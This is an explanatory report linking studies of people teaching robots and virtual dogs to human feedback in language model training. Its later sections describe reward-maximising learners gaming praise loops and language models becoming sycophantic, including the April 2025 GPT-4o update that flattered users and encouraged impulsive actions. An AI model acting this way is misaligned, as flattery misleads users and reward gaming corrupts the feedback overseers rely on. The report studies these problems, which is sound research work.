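# What studies of people teaching robots imply for human feedback in language model training

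## How people teach robots and how raters train language models

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number for how well it did, and shifts towards actions that earn higher numbers. In a video game, the number can be the score. Most useful tasks have no built-in score, because nobody knows how to write a formula for a tidy kitchen or a helpful answer, so researchers have asked people to judge the results instead.

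Since the mid-2000s, roboticists have asked untrained people to teach a real or simulated robot a task using praise and punishment. More recently, AI companies have paid people to judge the answers of language models (the programs behind chatbots) and have trained the models to give the kinds of answers people prefer. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In this report, a *teacher* is someone who gives feedback to a robot or simulated agent while it acts and learns, and a *rater* is someone who scores or compares language model answers for use in training.

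In experiments, people teaching robots praise too much, judge the learner against its own past performance, use the same signal in different ways, and change their effort over a session. Rating language model outputs differs from teaching robots at nearly every step, so these findings may not all apply to raters.

### A simulated robot learns to bake

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, asked eighteen people to teach a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake. The kitchen held flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray. Sophie could move around, pick things up, put them down and use one thing on another. There were roughly 10,000 possible situations, with two to seven actions available in each. The teachers could give Sophie only feedback, not instructions. They dragged a mouse up for a green, positive message or down for a red, negative one,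 and let go to send it.

In one turn of the loop, Sophie picks up the flour. The teacher approves and drags the mouse up, which sends a number between −1 and 1. The program uses that number to adjust its estimates of which actions lead to reward, then uses those estimates to choose its next action. It never pauses for the teacher, who sees what Sophie does next and decides whether to send another message.

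The *policy* is the learner's current way of choosing an action in each situation. The *reward* is the number the learner receives for a single step. The *value* of a situation is the total reward the learner can expect from then on, with later rewards counting for less. Picking up a spoon may bring no reward, but it has value because it leads to stirring. Sophie's program multiplied rewards by 0.75 for every step of delay, so a reward of 1 three steps away counts for about 0.42 now.

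The program used a standard algorithm called Q-learning. It keeps an estimate of the value of each action in each situation, and after every step it moves the estimate for the action it just took 30% of the way towards a target. The target is the reward just received plus 0.75 times the best estimate available in the next situation. If the estimate for picking up the flour is 0, the teacher gives a reward of 0.5, and the best next action has an estimate of 0.4, then the target is 0.8 and the new estimate is 0.24.

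The teacher sees none of this arithmetic, only the robot's behaviour. With Q-learning, that behaviour looks fairly random until the robot fails, starts over and suddenly does better. Several participants said Sophie improved in jumps. Still, they saw enough to adapt. The interface also let them attach a message to a particular object, which made no difference to the learning. Many people tried this early on, noticed that it "did not seem to be working" and stopped. All but one of the eighteen participants got Sophie to bake the cake.

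### A reward to collect, or a comment to learn from

Q-learning treats the teacher's messages as rewards to accumulate, so it can favor repeating one step over finishing the task. Suppose a teacher sends 0.5, meaning "good start", whenever Sophie picks up the flour, and nothing when Sophie puts it down. At Sophie's discount rate, picking it up and putting it down forever is worth about 1.14, more than the largest single message the teacher could send for a finished cake. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, call such loops positive reward cycles and report that earlier research often ran into them when it treated human feedback as reward.

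The alternative is to read the feedback as a comment on behaviour, such as "that was good" or "that was bad". *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes TAMER, the best-known program of this kind, which was built for teachers with no technical training. In each situation, a TAMER agent predicts what feedback the teacher would give to each available action and takes the action with the highest prediction. If the teacher then presses a key, the agent uses the difference between the actual and predicted feedback to correct its model of the teacher. If the teacher presses nothing, the agent leaves the model unchanged, because the teacher may have looked away or may be satisfied. A Q-learner would treat the same silence as a reward of zero and learn from it.

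A TAMER agent is similar to an ordinary reward learner. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Supplemental site for Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, give a recipe for converting the second into the first. Its main steps are to replace the reward with the human signal, skip the update when the person is silent, and set the discount factor to zero. The last step is the important one because it makes the agent disregard future praise, which removes the incentive to walk in circles collecting it. The teacher is supposed to have already considered an action's consequences when giving a "yes" or "no".

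In the puzzle game Tetris, agents trained this way learned quickly but did not reach the highest scores. Nine people trained them, pressing "p" to praise the last move and "n" to punish it, and by the third game the agents cleared an average of about 66 lines. A conventional reward learner cleared about 30 lines after hundreds of games when Knox and Stone ran it. Other programs eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but they needed thousands of games. In a second task, where a simulated car has to rock its way up a hill, actions came every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to comment on each one, so the program spread each key press over the actions taken 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier.

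TAMER relies on the assumption that people's feedback on an action depends on the action and not on how well the learner has been doing lately. Knox and Stone suspected that teachers raise their standards as the agent improves, but they had not tested this. MacGlashan and colleagues later did, and the discussion of how teachers judge a learner against its own past covers their results.

### From rated answers to a trained model

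In language model training the same terms apply with different contents. The situation is a prompt, the action is a whole answer, and the policy is the language model itself. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the standard pipeline in three stages:

1. The developer takes a model that has learned to predict text and trains it further on examples of good answers.
2. This model writes several answers to each prompt, raters compare them, and the developer fits a *reward model*, a second model that learns to predict which answer the raters prefer and can then score any answer at all.
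3. The developer trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues used this method to improve summaries, and in 2022 Ouyang and colleagues used it to train InstructGPT. People preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of much larger models without the extra training.

In *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues give three reasons for using a reward model instead of having raters score every answer: people find it hard to produce consistent numbers, their time costs money, and training needs far more scores than they could supply. Raters therefore label a small sample, and the reward model scores the rest. As a side effect, a rater's judgment goes into a dataset rather than directly to the learner,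 whereas Sophie's teacher sent a message and saw the next action a moment later.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends collecting 50,000 to 100,000 prompts with four to eight answers each, and having three raters judge every pair of answers, at two to five dollars per comparison. It also advises discarding pairs on which fewer than 70% of the raters agree. With three raters, a two-to-one split is only 67% agreement, so a pair is kept only if all three agree. These are one guide's rules of thumb, not a description of any particular company's practice, but they show how much variation among raters can be removed before training begins.

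Most raters make *pairwise comparisons*, choosing the better of two answers to the same prompt. The other common form of feedback is the *absolute rating*, where a rater judges one answer on its own, such as with a thumbs-up or a score out of 100. Some projects collect both. For *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which concerns AI agents that handle personal information, annotators chose between two responses, marked whether each one leaked something sensitive or left out something needed, and explained their judgments in writing.

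To turn comparisons into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that every answer has a score r, and that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose the reward model currently gives A a score of 3 and B a score of 2. From the difference of 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that a rater picks A. If the rater picks A, the reward model was roughly right, and the fitting procedure widens the gap a little. If the rater picks B, the error counts about four times as heavily (1.31 against 0.31 on the usual logarithmic measure), and the procedure narrows the gap by more. Scores of 13 and 12 would also have given 73%, because the formula uses only the difference between the scores. This matters a great deal for the question of excessive praise.

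The *Hitchhiker's Guide* regards an accuracy of 68–75% on fresh comparisons as good, so even a good reward model gets a quarter or more of them wrong. To limit the effect of these errors, the third stage includes a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Roughly, if the language model has become ten times as likely to write a given answer as it was at the start, training subtracts the natural logarithm of ten, about 2.3, times a chosen weight from that answer's score. At a weight of 0.1, the answer loses 0.23 points. Training therefore favors an overrated answer only if the reward model overrates it by a fair margin.

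RLHF treats human feedback partly as comment and partly as reward. Like TAMER, it first learns to predict human judgments, but it then uses the predictions as a reward to maximise. Each answer typically gets one score at its end, so the model can't fall into the simplest kind of praise loop, in which an agent earns repeated rewards by, for example, picking up flour and putting it down again. But the training searches very thoroughly for answers that score well, including those that do so by mistake. A Tetris teacher who saw the agent exploiting a mistake could press "n" right away, while RLHF raters can't correct one until the next batch of ratings.

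According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, companies usually run the pipeline more than once, updating the preference data and the reward models each time. Some skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the compared pairs, a method called Direct Preference Optimization. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) treats this method as closely related to RLHF for most purposes, because it learns from the same human preferences.

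### What people still rate in 2025 and 2026

Language models are now trained with AI feedback and automatic checks as well as human ratings. In AI feedback, a language model judges the answers. In an automatic check, a program compares a mathematical answer with the known solution or runs code against tests, so nobody has to judge the answer.

Companies still use human raters, however. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, states that the company hires workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". It describes the later training as aimed at the values in the company's constitution, a written account of how the model should behave. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" among the model's training text. Neither statement shows how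 many of those preferences came from people and how many from other models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* is vaguer. It mentions synthetic data and human-generated text, either of which could include judgments of answers.

The bianet article *Humans in the machine* describes lawyers, programmers, bankers and reporters who write prompts, evaluate a model's reasoning and grade its output for companies such as OpenAI and Meta. These workers are more specialised than the word "crowdworker" suggests.

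People also check the results after training. In a small example from *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), non-expert annotators compared a model before and after reinforcement learning without knowing which was which. Their majority verdict favoured the trained model in 50.7% of cases, favoured the original in 8.7%, and was a tie in about 41%. AI judges also favoured the trained model overall, but their majority verdict was a tie in only 23.3% of cases.

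Findings about human teachers don't apply to the part of training that a program can check, except through the people who write the tests. They may matter for tone, helpfulness, tact and other things that somebody has to judge. Replacing the rater with an AI judge doesn't fully avoid the problem. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends AI judges as ten times cheaper and cites 85–90% agreement with humans, but a judge that shared a common human bias would also agree with humans often.

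### Three questions for every finding

Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, classify feedback in terms of the person, the interface and the model. A habit seen in people who teach robots can fail to carry over to raters at any of these points. This suggests asking whether the cause of the habit is present among raters, whether they can express it on the rating form, and whether training cancels or amplifies it.

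Fifteen of Sophie's eighteen teachers sent positive messages about the empty bowl or tray while it was still on the shelf. An empty bowl on a shelf is not an achievement, so Thomaz and colleagues concluded that these people were hinting at what to do next. People give such hints because they see a learner about to act. A rater sees a finished answer and has no next action to guide, so this habit fails the first question. It would probably fail the second too, because a choice between A and B leaves no room for a hint.

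Other habits can reach the training data without biasing what the model learns. Kaufmann and colleagues list a tendency, familiar from survey research, to favour whichever option comes first or last. Raters are prone to it, and pairwise comparisons record it. But if the software shuffles the order of the answers, the bias helps good and bad answers equally. It then makes the labels noisier and brings the scores closer together without teaching the model to prefer any particular kind of answer.

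Shuffling the order of answers does not correct raters' preference for long ones, because an answer is the same length in any position. The reward model learns this preference, and the third stage of training then raises scores by making answers longer. A slight preference in the raters can become a strong habit in the model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* advises a penalty on length once its correlation with the score exceeds 0.3. That is sensible, but it only works for a bias that somebody has thought to measure.

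## Too much praise, and what comparisons cancel

Pairwise comparisons mostly cancel the effect of excessive praise, as a few lines of arithmetic show. Without comparisons, excessive praise looks like the habit of robot teachers most likely to harm a language model. People praise robots that are wandering at random, so raters may also praise mediocre answers, and training would then have little to learn from. A narrower problem remains even with comparisons, and it has already caused trouble in a commercial chatbot.

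### The first quarter of a session

On average, 69.8% of a teacher's messages to Sophie, the simulated kitchen robot, were positive. Most of the eighteen participants sent more positive messages than negative ones even in the first quarter of the session, when Sophie was still far from behaving correctly. This counts against Thomaz and colleagues' initial explanation, that teachers gave more praise because Sophie got better at baking.

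The 69.8% figure doesn't measure excess praise, because the study has no count of how many of Sophie's actions deserved praise. Even a robot acting at random in a kitchen does some sensible things, like picking up a spoon, that a teacher could fairly reward. Some of the green messages were also hints rather than judgments of what Sophie had done. For eight teachers, fewer than half of the messages about particular objects concerned the object Sophie had last used. A hint towards the right object is a positive message, so hints raise the share of praise even when no teacher has overrated an action. The first-quarter result is still good evidence of a lean towards praise, but the size of the excess is unknown.

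Thomaz and colleagues offer two explanations for the excess praise. The first is that people treat the robot as a pupil who needs encouragement, and feel bad about punishing it. Several participants said in interviews that they expected Sophie to learn better from praise. The second is that the robot doesn't visibly react to criticism. When a Q-learner receives a red message, it adjusts an estimate and carries on, so a teacher may conclude that it ignores criticism and stop criticising.

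These explanations call for different remedies, and Thomaz and colleagues planned a new version of the game to explore both. Sophie would respond to a red message by undoing her last action where possible, for example by putting down what she had just picked up. Teachers would also get a separate way to send general encouragement. The first explanation would gain support if much of the praise moved to the encouragement channel, and the second if the undo behaviour made positive and negative messages more balanced.

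The study's third main finding was that teachers gave more feedback per action as the session went on and they worked out how Sophie learned.

A small experiment with a physical robot gives the social explanation some support. Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025), in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, asked fourteen people to judge a robot trying to pick up a soft toy and move it to a target. The robot wore either a cute face, with large eyes set low, or a plainer one. For each face, participants watched recordings of two successful runs and two failed ones, and could press "p" to praise or "n" to criticise at any point. On average, they gave the cute robot 2.65 positive signals for every negative one, compared with 1.71 for the plain robot. Neither robot reacted to criticism, so a lack of reaction cannot explain the difference.

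The difference may be due to chance, however. A one-tailed test, which is easier to pass because it only looks for an effect in the expected direction, still gave a p-value of 0.061, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The surplus of praise for both faces is more striking, because half of the runs were clear failures, though a failed run can contain some good movements, so the failure rate is only a rough guide to how much praise was deserved. Some participants encouraged the robot aloud or said that it was trying its best. Eggers and colleagues also cite Knox and Stone's finding that 17% of the people training a Tetris agent kept praising it while it played terribly.

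### Praise as a comment on an action

Teachers can also think of feedback as either a reward to collect or a comment to learn from. Someone who gives a dog a biscuit may mean it as an incentive, or as a sign that the dog has just done the right thing. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) described experiments that can tell these two views apart. The experiments use positive reward cycles, which are loops of praise that can trap a reward-maximising learner. A teacher who means biscuits as incentives should avoid creating such loops, or remove any they notice, while a teacher who means them as signs has no reason to worry about them.

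The participants trained virtual dogs on a grid of nine tiles. Each dog started in the bottom left corner and had to reach a house in the top right without stepping on the four garden tiles in the bottom right, which meant going up twice and then right twice. After each step, the participant moved a slider that ranged from a mild electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1), with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between.

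In the first experiment, 39 people each judged 24 isolated steps, which covered every possible move on the grid. Each step involved a different dog, so nobody was responding to a particular dog's progress. The researchers then checked what a dog could earn by walking in loops. One loop, which took three correct steps towards the house and then went back through the garden to the start, earned an average of +1.20 each time around. The researchers also asked participants what they thought a dog would prefer, such as whether it would choose two scoldings followed by four praises over nothing at all. Based on their own answers, 36 of the 39 participants had given feedback that made at least one loop worthwhile for a dog.

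Shocks and biscuits might seem like punishments and rewards, while scolding and praise seem like communication, so a scale that mixes them is hard to interpret. In a follow-up that separated them, 40 people used a scale of shock, tap, rub and biscuit, and another 40 used only spoken scolding and praise. Loops appeared in the feedback of 36 people in the first group and 35 in the second.

A teacher might still intend to withdraw the extra rewards once the dog has learned the task. To test this, the researchers had 37 people train a single dog whose improvement was programmed in advance. After two days of perfect performance, the dog still earned an average of +0.67 for walking the circuit through the garden. Ho, Littman and colleagues had already published this experiment and the first one in 2015, in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, so the two papers do not independently confirm each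 other. According to the earlier paper, 24 of the 37 people gave the circuit a positive total. In a longer version with 41 new participants and seven perfect days, the average fell to +0.19, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Praise for the correct steps along the way had faded but not disappeared. The evidence for loops is therefore weaker once a dog has performed well for a long time, at least for this circuit.

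In the last set of experiments, the dogs actually learned from feedback. Each of the three experiments had 180 participants, who trained one of six programs over ten simulated days. Four of the programs maximised reward, and two treated feedback as a sign of whether the action was correct. People taught all six to stay on the path, but had far more success getting those two into the house. The reward-maximisers tended to walk back and forth collecting praise. Simulated teachers that saved their praise for arrival at the house and punished wrong turns taught all six programs successfully, so the task itself was not too hard for the reward-maximisers.

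The human teachers did not adapt either: they praised intermediate steps about as much when the dog was exploiting the praise as when it was not. Replacing the dog with a virtual four-year-old made no difference. Ho and colleagues note that the better a program was at maximising reward, the worse people generally were at training it.

Discussions of positive bias often confuse how much praise people give with where they give it. In the first experiment, feedback averaged −0.03, so people gave nearly equal amounts of praise and punishment. The loops still appeared because of where the praise fell. This balance also contrasts with Sophie's teachers, whose feedback was 69.8% positive. One likely reason is that Ho's participants had to respond to every step, including the bad ones, while Sophie's teachers chose when to send a message and may have withheld criticism.

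### What extra praise does to a learner that collects it

Loops do not need surplus praise, but surplus praise makes them worse. Take a learner with a discount factor of 0.9, so that a reward counts for 10% less with each step of delay. Suppose a loop earns +1, +1, +1 and −1 before returning to its start. The first lap is worth

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 − 0.729 = 1.981

Each lap starts four steps after the previous one, so it is worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.656, times as much. Walking the loop forever is therefore worth 1.981 / (1 − 0.6561), or about 5.76. Suppose that going straight to the goal earns +1, +1 and a final +3, after which the task ends. That is worth 1 + 0.9 + 2.43 = 4.33. A learner that maximises reward will choose the loop, even though the teacher gave the biggest reward for finishing.

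The teacher could fix this by raising the final reward to about 4.8 or the punishment to about −1.7. But Sophie's scale ran only from −1 to 1, so a teacher there would have had to give less praise for the intermediate steps, which is hard for someone who wants to encourage a beginner. In this example, with full praise for the finish and full punishment for the step back, each intermediate step could earn no more than about 0.49.

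How heavily the learner discounts future reward also matters. At Sophie's discount factor of 0.75, the same loop is worth only 2.77 and the route to the goal is worth 3.44, so the learner finishes the task. This may be part of why 17 of Sophie's 18 teachers succeeded with a reward-maximising program while Ho's participants struggled.

Suppose the teacher now adds 0.5 to every message, good or bad. At a discount factor of 0.75, the extra 0.5 per step adds 2 to the value of an endless loop but only 1.16 to the value of the three steps to the goal. The loop rises to 4.77 and the goal to 4.59, so the learner stops finishing the task. The teacher still ranks the steps the same way, but a flat bonus for every step favours whatever takes more steps.

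TAMER avoids this problem because adding 0.5 to every prediction doesn't change which action ranks highest. But teachers often have only two keys, so they can't raise every rating by half a point. A generous teacher instead presses "p" for both the right move and the wrong one, and the feedback no longer distinguishes them. When Eggers and colleagues tested TAMER in a small grid game with two-thirds of the feedback positive, it never got a good score.

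Their remedy was to switch some praise to criticism at random whenever a person praised too many bad actions. This improved the scores in a few trials. However, the program used the game's own reward to identify bad actions, and human feedback is much less necessary when such a reward is available.

### What a comparison cancels

Comparisons handle general generosity better, because raising the value of both answers by the same amount doesn't change how often the rater prefers one to the other. Suppose a rater values one answer at 1.0 and another at 0.4. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap of 0.6 means that the rater picks the better answer about 65% of the time. If a generous mood raises both values by 0.5, to 1.5 and 0.9, the gap is still 0.6 and the rater still picks the better answer about 65% of the time.

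| What happens to the rater's values | Better answer | Worse answer | Chance of picking the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra praise | 1.0 | 0.4 | 65% |
| Both answers gain 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 65% |
| Only the worse answer gains 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 45% |

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, state the general point: comparisons determine the reward model's scores only up to an added constant. A constant would do no harm in the next stage of training either. In the idealised version of that stage, the trained model's probability of giving an answer is proportional to

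(starting probability) × exp(score / w)

where w is the weight on the KL penalty. Adding a constant to every score multiplies all of these quantities by the same factor, and the factor drops out when the probabilities are scaled to add up to one. So even if raters scored answers one at a time and were too kind to all of them, the language model would end up the same, provided that the kindness was equal for all answers to the same prompt.

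This depends on each answer getting one score. If a developer added up scores over the steps of a long task or the turns of a conversation, a flat bonus per step or turn would favour going on longer, as it did for Sophie. Too much praise would also matter with thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, because a very generous rater would give everything a thumbs-up and the ratings wouldn't show any differences between answers.

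Pairwise comparisons don't let a habit of over-praise show, which was the second of the three questions, because a rater who chooses one answer must reject the other. The cause of the habit, which the first question was about, is probably absent too. Sophie's teachers could watch a little robot struggle and cheer it on, whereas a rater reads two finished texts and usually has no pupil to encourage. A chatbot's friendly manner might bring back some of the urge to encourage, much as the cute face may have done, but the effect would still cancel if it made both answers equally likeable.

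In the last row of the table, however, the worse answer gains 0.8 because it flatters the reader, while the better one gains nothing, so the rater prefers the worse answer more often than not. A comparison removes praise that every answer receives, but it still records praise that depends on what an answer contains, and that praise cannot be distinguished from a judgment of quality.

### Agreement does not cancel

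The best-studied case of such praise is sycophancy, a language model's tendency to go along with what the user believes even when the user is wrong. It resembles the over-praise of robots, but Sophie's teachers were kind to the learner, while a rater who prefers a flattering answer rewards the learner for being kind to the user. The robot studies therefore give little reason to expect sycophancy, and the evidence for it has to come from language models.

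In 2023, Sharma and colleagues analysed existing human preference data. According to Shapira and colleagues' summary, they found that raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. Sharma and colleagues also found sycophancy in several commercial assistants. These findings made raters a plausible source of sycophancy but did not show how a bias in their choices leads to sycophantic behaviour in the model.

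Shapira and colleagues explain how a slight preference for flattery among raters can make a model flatter much more often. In the idealised formula above, training multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by exp(gap / w), where the gap is the flattering answer's score minus the honest one's. The last row of the table gives a gap of 0.2, which means raters preferred the flattering answer in only 55% of comparisons. Suppose the weight w is 0.1, and the model starts out giving the flattering answer 30% of the time. Training multiplies the odds by exp(2), or about 7.4, so the model now gives it 76% of the time. Without the extra 0.8 for flattery, the gap would have been −0.6, and training would have reduced flattery to about 0.1%.

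The effect also depends on how often the model flatters before training. If it already strongly favors the right answer and flatters in only 1% of cases, the same training raises that to about 7%. More generally, according to the paper, the effect is largest when the model is about as likely to agree with the user as to correct them, and it nearly vanishes when the model strongly favors one or the other.

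Only pairs in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects the user contribute to the gap. If both answers agree or both correct, choosing between them doesn't measure a preference for agreement. The size of each preference matters as well as its direction, because Bradley–Terry scores depend on the logarithm of the odds, which gives a lopsided result more weight than a narrow one. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 5% of the time in the tenth, where the user's mistake is glaring. The nine pairs contribute about 0.2 each to the log-odds total and the tenth about −2.9. The average is slightly negative, so the reward model favours correction overall, although raters more often prefer agreement in nine pairs out of ten.

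This average reliably predicts the direction of the change only when training pressure is light. Under heavy pressure, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can make the model more sycophantic, even when agreeing answers score lower on average.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and added a wrong suggestion or a challenge from the user, such as "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each question, they had a language model write 64 answers that went along with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts, then scored them all with the reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. This happened slightly more often with challenges than with tentative suggestions.

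They also tested whether the gap predicts behaviour. They drew several answers from a model and kept the one that the reward model scored highest, which is a simple substitute for training. Drawing more answers made the chosen answer more sycophantic on questions where the reward model gave agreement higher scores, and more truthful on the rest. That is fairly strong evidence that a reward model's scores cause the change.

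The evidence that raters caused those scores is weaker, because no rater took part in the experiment. A reward model may score a false answer higher because raters like agreement, or because it lacks the information needed to identify the correction as correct. The 30–40% figure doesn't separate these cases. It also comes from public reward models, which may differ from those that AI companies use in their products. And on most questions the reward models scored the truthful answer higher, so training on human preferences doesn't always produce sycophancy.

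Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why a rater might favour agreement. The rater may find the agreeing answer kinder to the user, or may share the user's mistake and think the answer is right. People who rate answers to their own questions will share any mistake in the question, so Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this arrangement produces more sycophantic models than having someone else do the rating. They haven't tested this, but an AI company could easily check it.

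### Why more data and more raters do not help

Discarding the pairs on which raters disagree strengthens any lean toward flattery that the raters share. Suppose three raters judge independently, each picks the flattering answer 55% of the time, and the developer keeps only unanimous verdicts. All three choose the flattering answer in 16.6% of cases and the honest one in 9.1%. Among the pairs that remain, flattery wins 65% of the time, and the gap in scores grows from 0.2 to 0.6. The filter strengthens sound shared judgments in the same way, so it can still be useful, but it doesn't protect against a bias that most raters have.

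*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes a related argument about raters who work under the same stressful conditions. If those conditions push everyone's preferences in the same direction, checking whether raters agree with each other won't reveal the bias. The paper proposes a hypothesis and a way to test it, but has no data from raters. The same argument applies to a shared liking for answers that agree with the user, for which Sharma's analysis provides data.

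*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) goes further and argues that sycophancy is built into comparisons. On this view, raters have to reduce a complicated judgment to a single choice, agreeableness still comes through because it is a simple surface feature, and no amount of preference data can fix the problem. It is right that more data won't help if the extra data comes from the same kind of raters under the same instructions, because a larger sample only measures their bias more precisely. But the claim about comparisons themselves is too strong. In Shapira's analysis the format is neutral. If raters favour correction strongly enough in the pairs that matter, the same comparisons teach the model to correct people, and the reward models in the experiment did favour correction on most of the questions. The way raters choose needs to change, and fact-checking tools or raters who know the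 subject might achieve that.

Failing that, a developer can correct the score. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the scores of answers that agree with a false belief, just large enough to stop training from making the model more sycophantic. In the example above, the penalty would be 0.2, and the model would still flatter 30% of the time, as it did at the start. The method requires a program that can reliably detect agreement, which is difficult when an answer endorses a belief only through what it leaves out. A model in training might learn to agree in ways that the detector misses.

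### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, a model in OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, went wrong in this way in April 2025. The new version flattered users and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

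In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that the update added, among other changes, a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This seemed sensible because "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

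OpenAI's published account leaves open how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs signal. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said that several changes, each of which had looked good alone, may have contributed in combination. They included new ways of using fresher data and the chatbot's memory of past conversations. The account doesn't describe a test that removed the thumbs signal and kept everything else.

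The account is more informative about why nobody stopped the release. OpenAI's pre-launch checks included no specific test for sycophancy. The company gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers and how they used the product. These users seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' response. The trial could hardly have caught the problem, since it relied on much the same kind of judgment as the new reward signal. If users reward flattery, a more flattering model will do well on both.

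Chatbot thumbs also match the arrangement that Shapira and colleagues suspect is the worst, because the person rating the answer is the one who asked the question. Someone who has just shared a business plan or a grievance has more of a stake in hearing that the plan is good or the grievance is justified than a paid rater reading the same conversation. The GPT-4o episode fits this conjecture but can't confirm it, because that update included so many changes.

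A separate question is whether chatbot users over-praise in general, as Sophie's teachers seem to have done. If they do, thumbs-up should outnumber thumbs-down even for mediocre answers. OpenAI's account doesn't give the split between the two. A count would be useful but easy to misread, because clicking is voluntary, as sending a message to Sophie was. Users who click mainly when they are annoyed would produce many thumbs-down even if they were content most of the time.

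Developers can also infer little from the overall split about what a model will learn from the ratings. Suppose that on one service, 95% of the people who vote give a flattering answer a thumbs-up and 90% give an honest answer one. On another service, whose users rate more harshly, the figures are 15% and 10%. The first service seems to have a strong positive bias and the second a strong negative one, but training on either set of ratings would push the model towards flattery.

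## Judging the learner against its own past

People can also become harsher judges as the learner improves and they expect more of it. A dog owner who praised a puppy for sitting may say nothing when the grown dog does the same. Knox and Stone suspected that people training software do this too. If people rating a language model also raise their standards, an answer's rating depends partly on when they rated it. Asking raters to choose between two answers removes most of the problem, but some other ways of collecting and using ratings don't.

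### One step, three histories

MacGlashan and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and had them train a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing green ones. They told each person that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and showed examples of all three. A bad dog walked straight through the green tiles, while a good dog took the shortest route around them. An alright dog also avoided the green tiles but started by moving left, which made its route longer. After every step, the participant set a slider like the one in Ho's experiments, here running from −50 to 50.

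Each participant watched one dog make three trips, and the dog followed a script regardless of the participant's feedback. On the first two trips the dog performed badly, alright or well, depending on the participant's group. On the third trip it performed alright in every group, so its first step was the same move from the same tile, and only its earlier performance differed between groups.

| Dog's behaviour on the first two trips | Mean feedback on the step | Median feedback |
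|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People who had seen a bad dog gave significantly higher feedback than people in either of the other groups (p < 0.01 for each, corrected for multiple comparisons). The "alright" and "good" groups did not differ significantly. So the experiment shows that people are kinder to a learner that has just improved, but not that they are harsher to one that has just got worse than to one that has stayed the same.

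Whether the bad dogs' trainers were giving praise, rather than milder criticism, is also less certain. Their mean feedback was significantly above zero only on a one-sided test (p < 0.05), and the reported test statistic of 1.71 would give a two-sided p-value of about 0.09. MacGlashan and colleagues don't state how many people took part. The reported means, spreads and test statistics would fit groups of roughly 15 to 20 people, though that is a crude estimate.

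Tiredness, the usual alternative explanation when praise fades during a session, can't explain this result, because all three groups judged this step at the same point. A more plausible worry is that some participants may have responded to a label as much as to what they saw, since the experimenters had told them outright whether their dog was bad or good. People who rate language models are rarely told so clearly what to expect.

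### Advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people's feedback resembles a quantity called the *advantage*, which measures how much better an action is than what the learner would do on average in that situation:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in situation s and then carrying on as usual. V(s), the value of the situation, is the average of Q(s, a) over the available actions, weighted by how often the learner takes each one in that situation.

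Suppose a learner has two options, worth 9 and 2, and takes the better one 10% of the time. Its expected value, V, is then 2.7, so the better action has an advantage of 6.3. The advantage falls to 3.5 when the learner takes that action half the time, and to 0.7 at 90%. A teacher whose feedback followed the advantage would praise the action strongly at first and less as the learner improved. The same teacher would praise a mediocre action from a bad learner and criticise it from a good one. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that professional animal trainers learn to do both deliberately.

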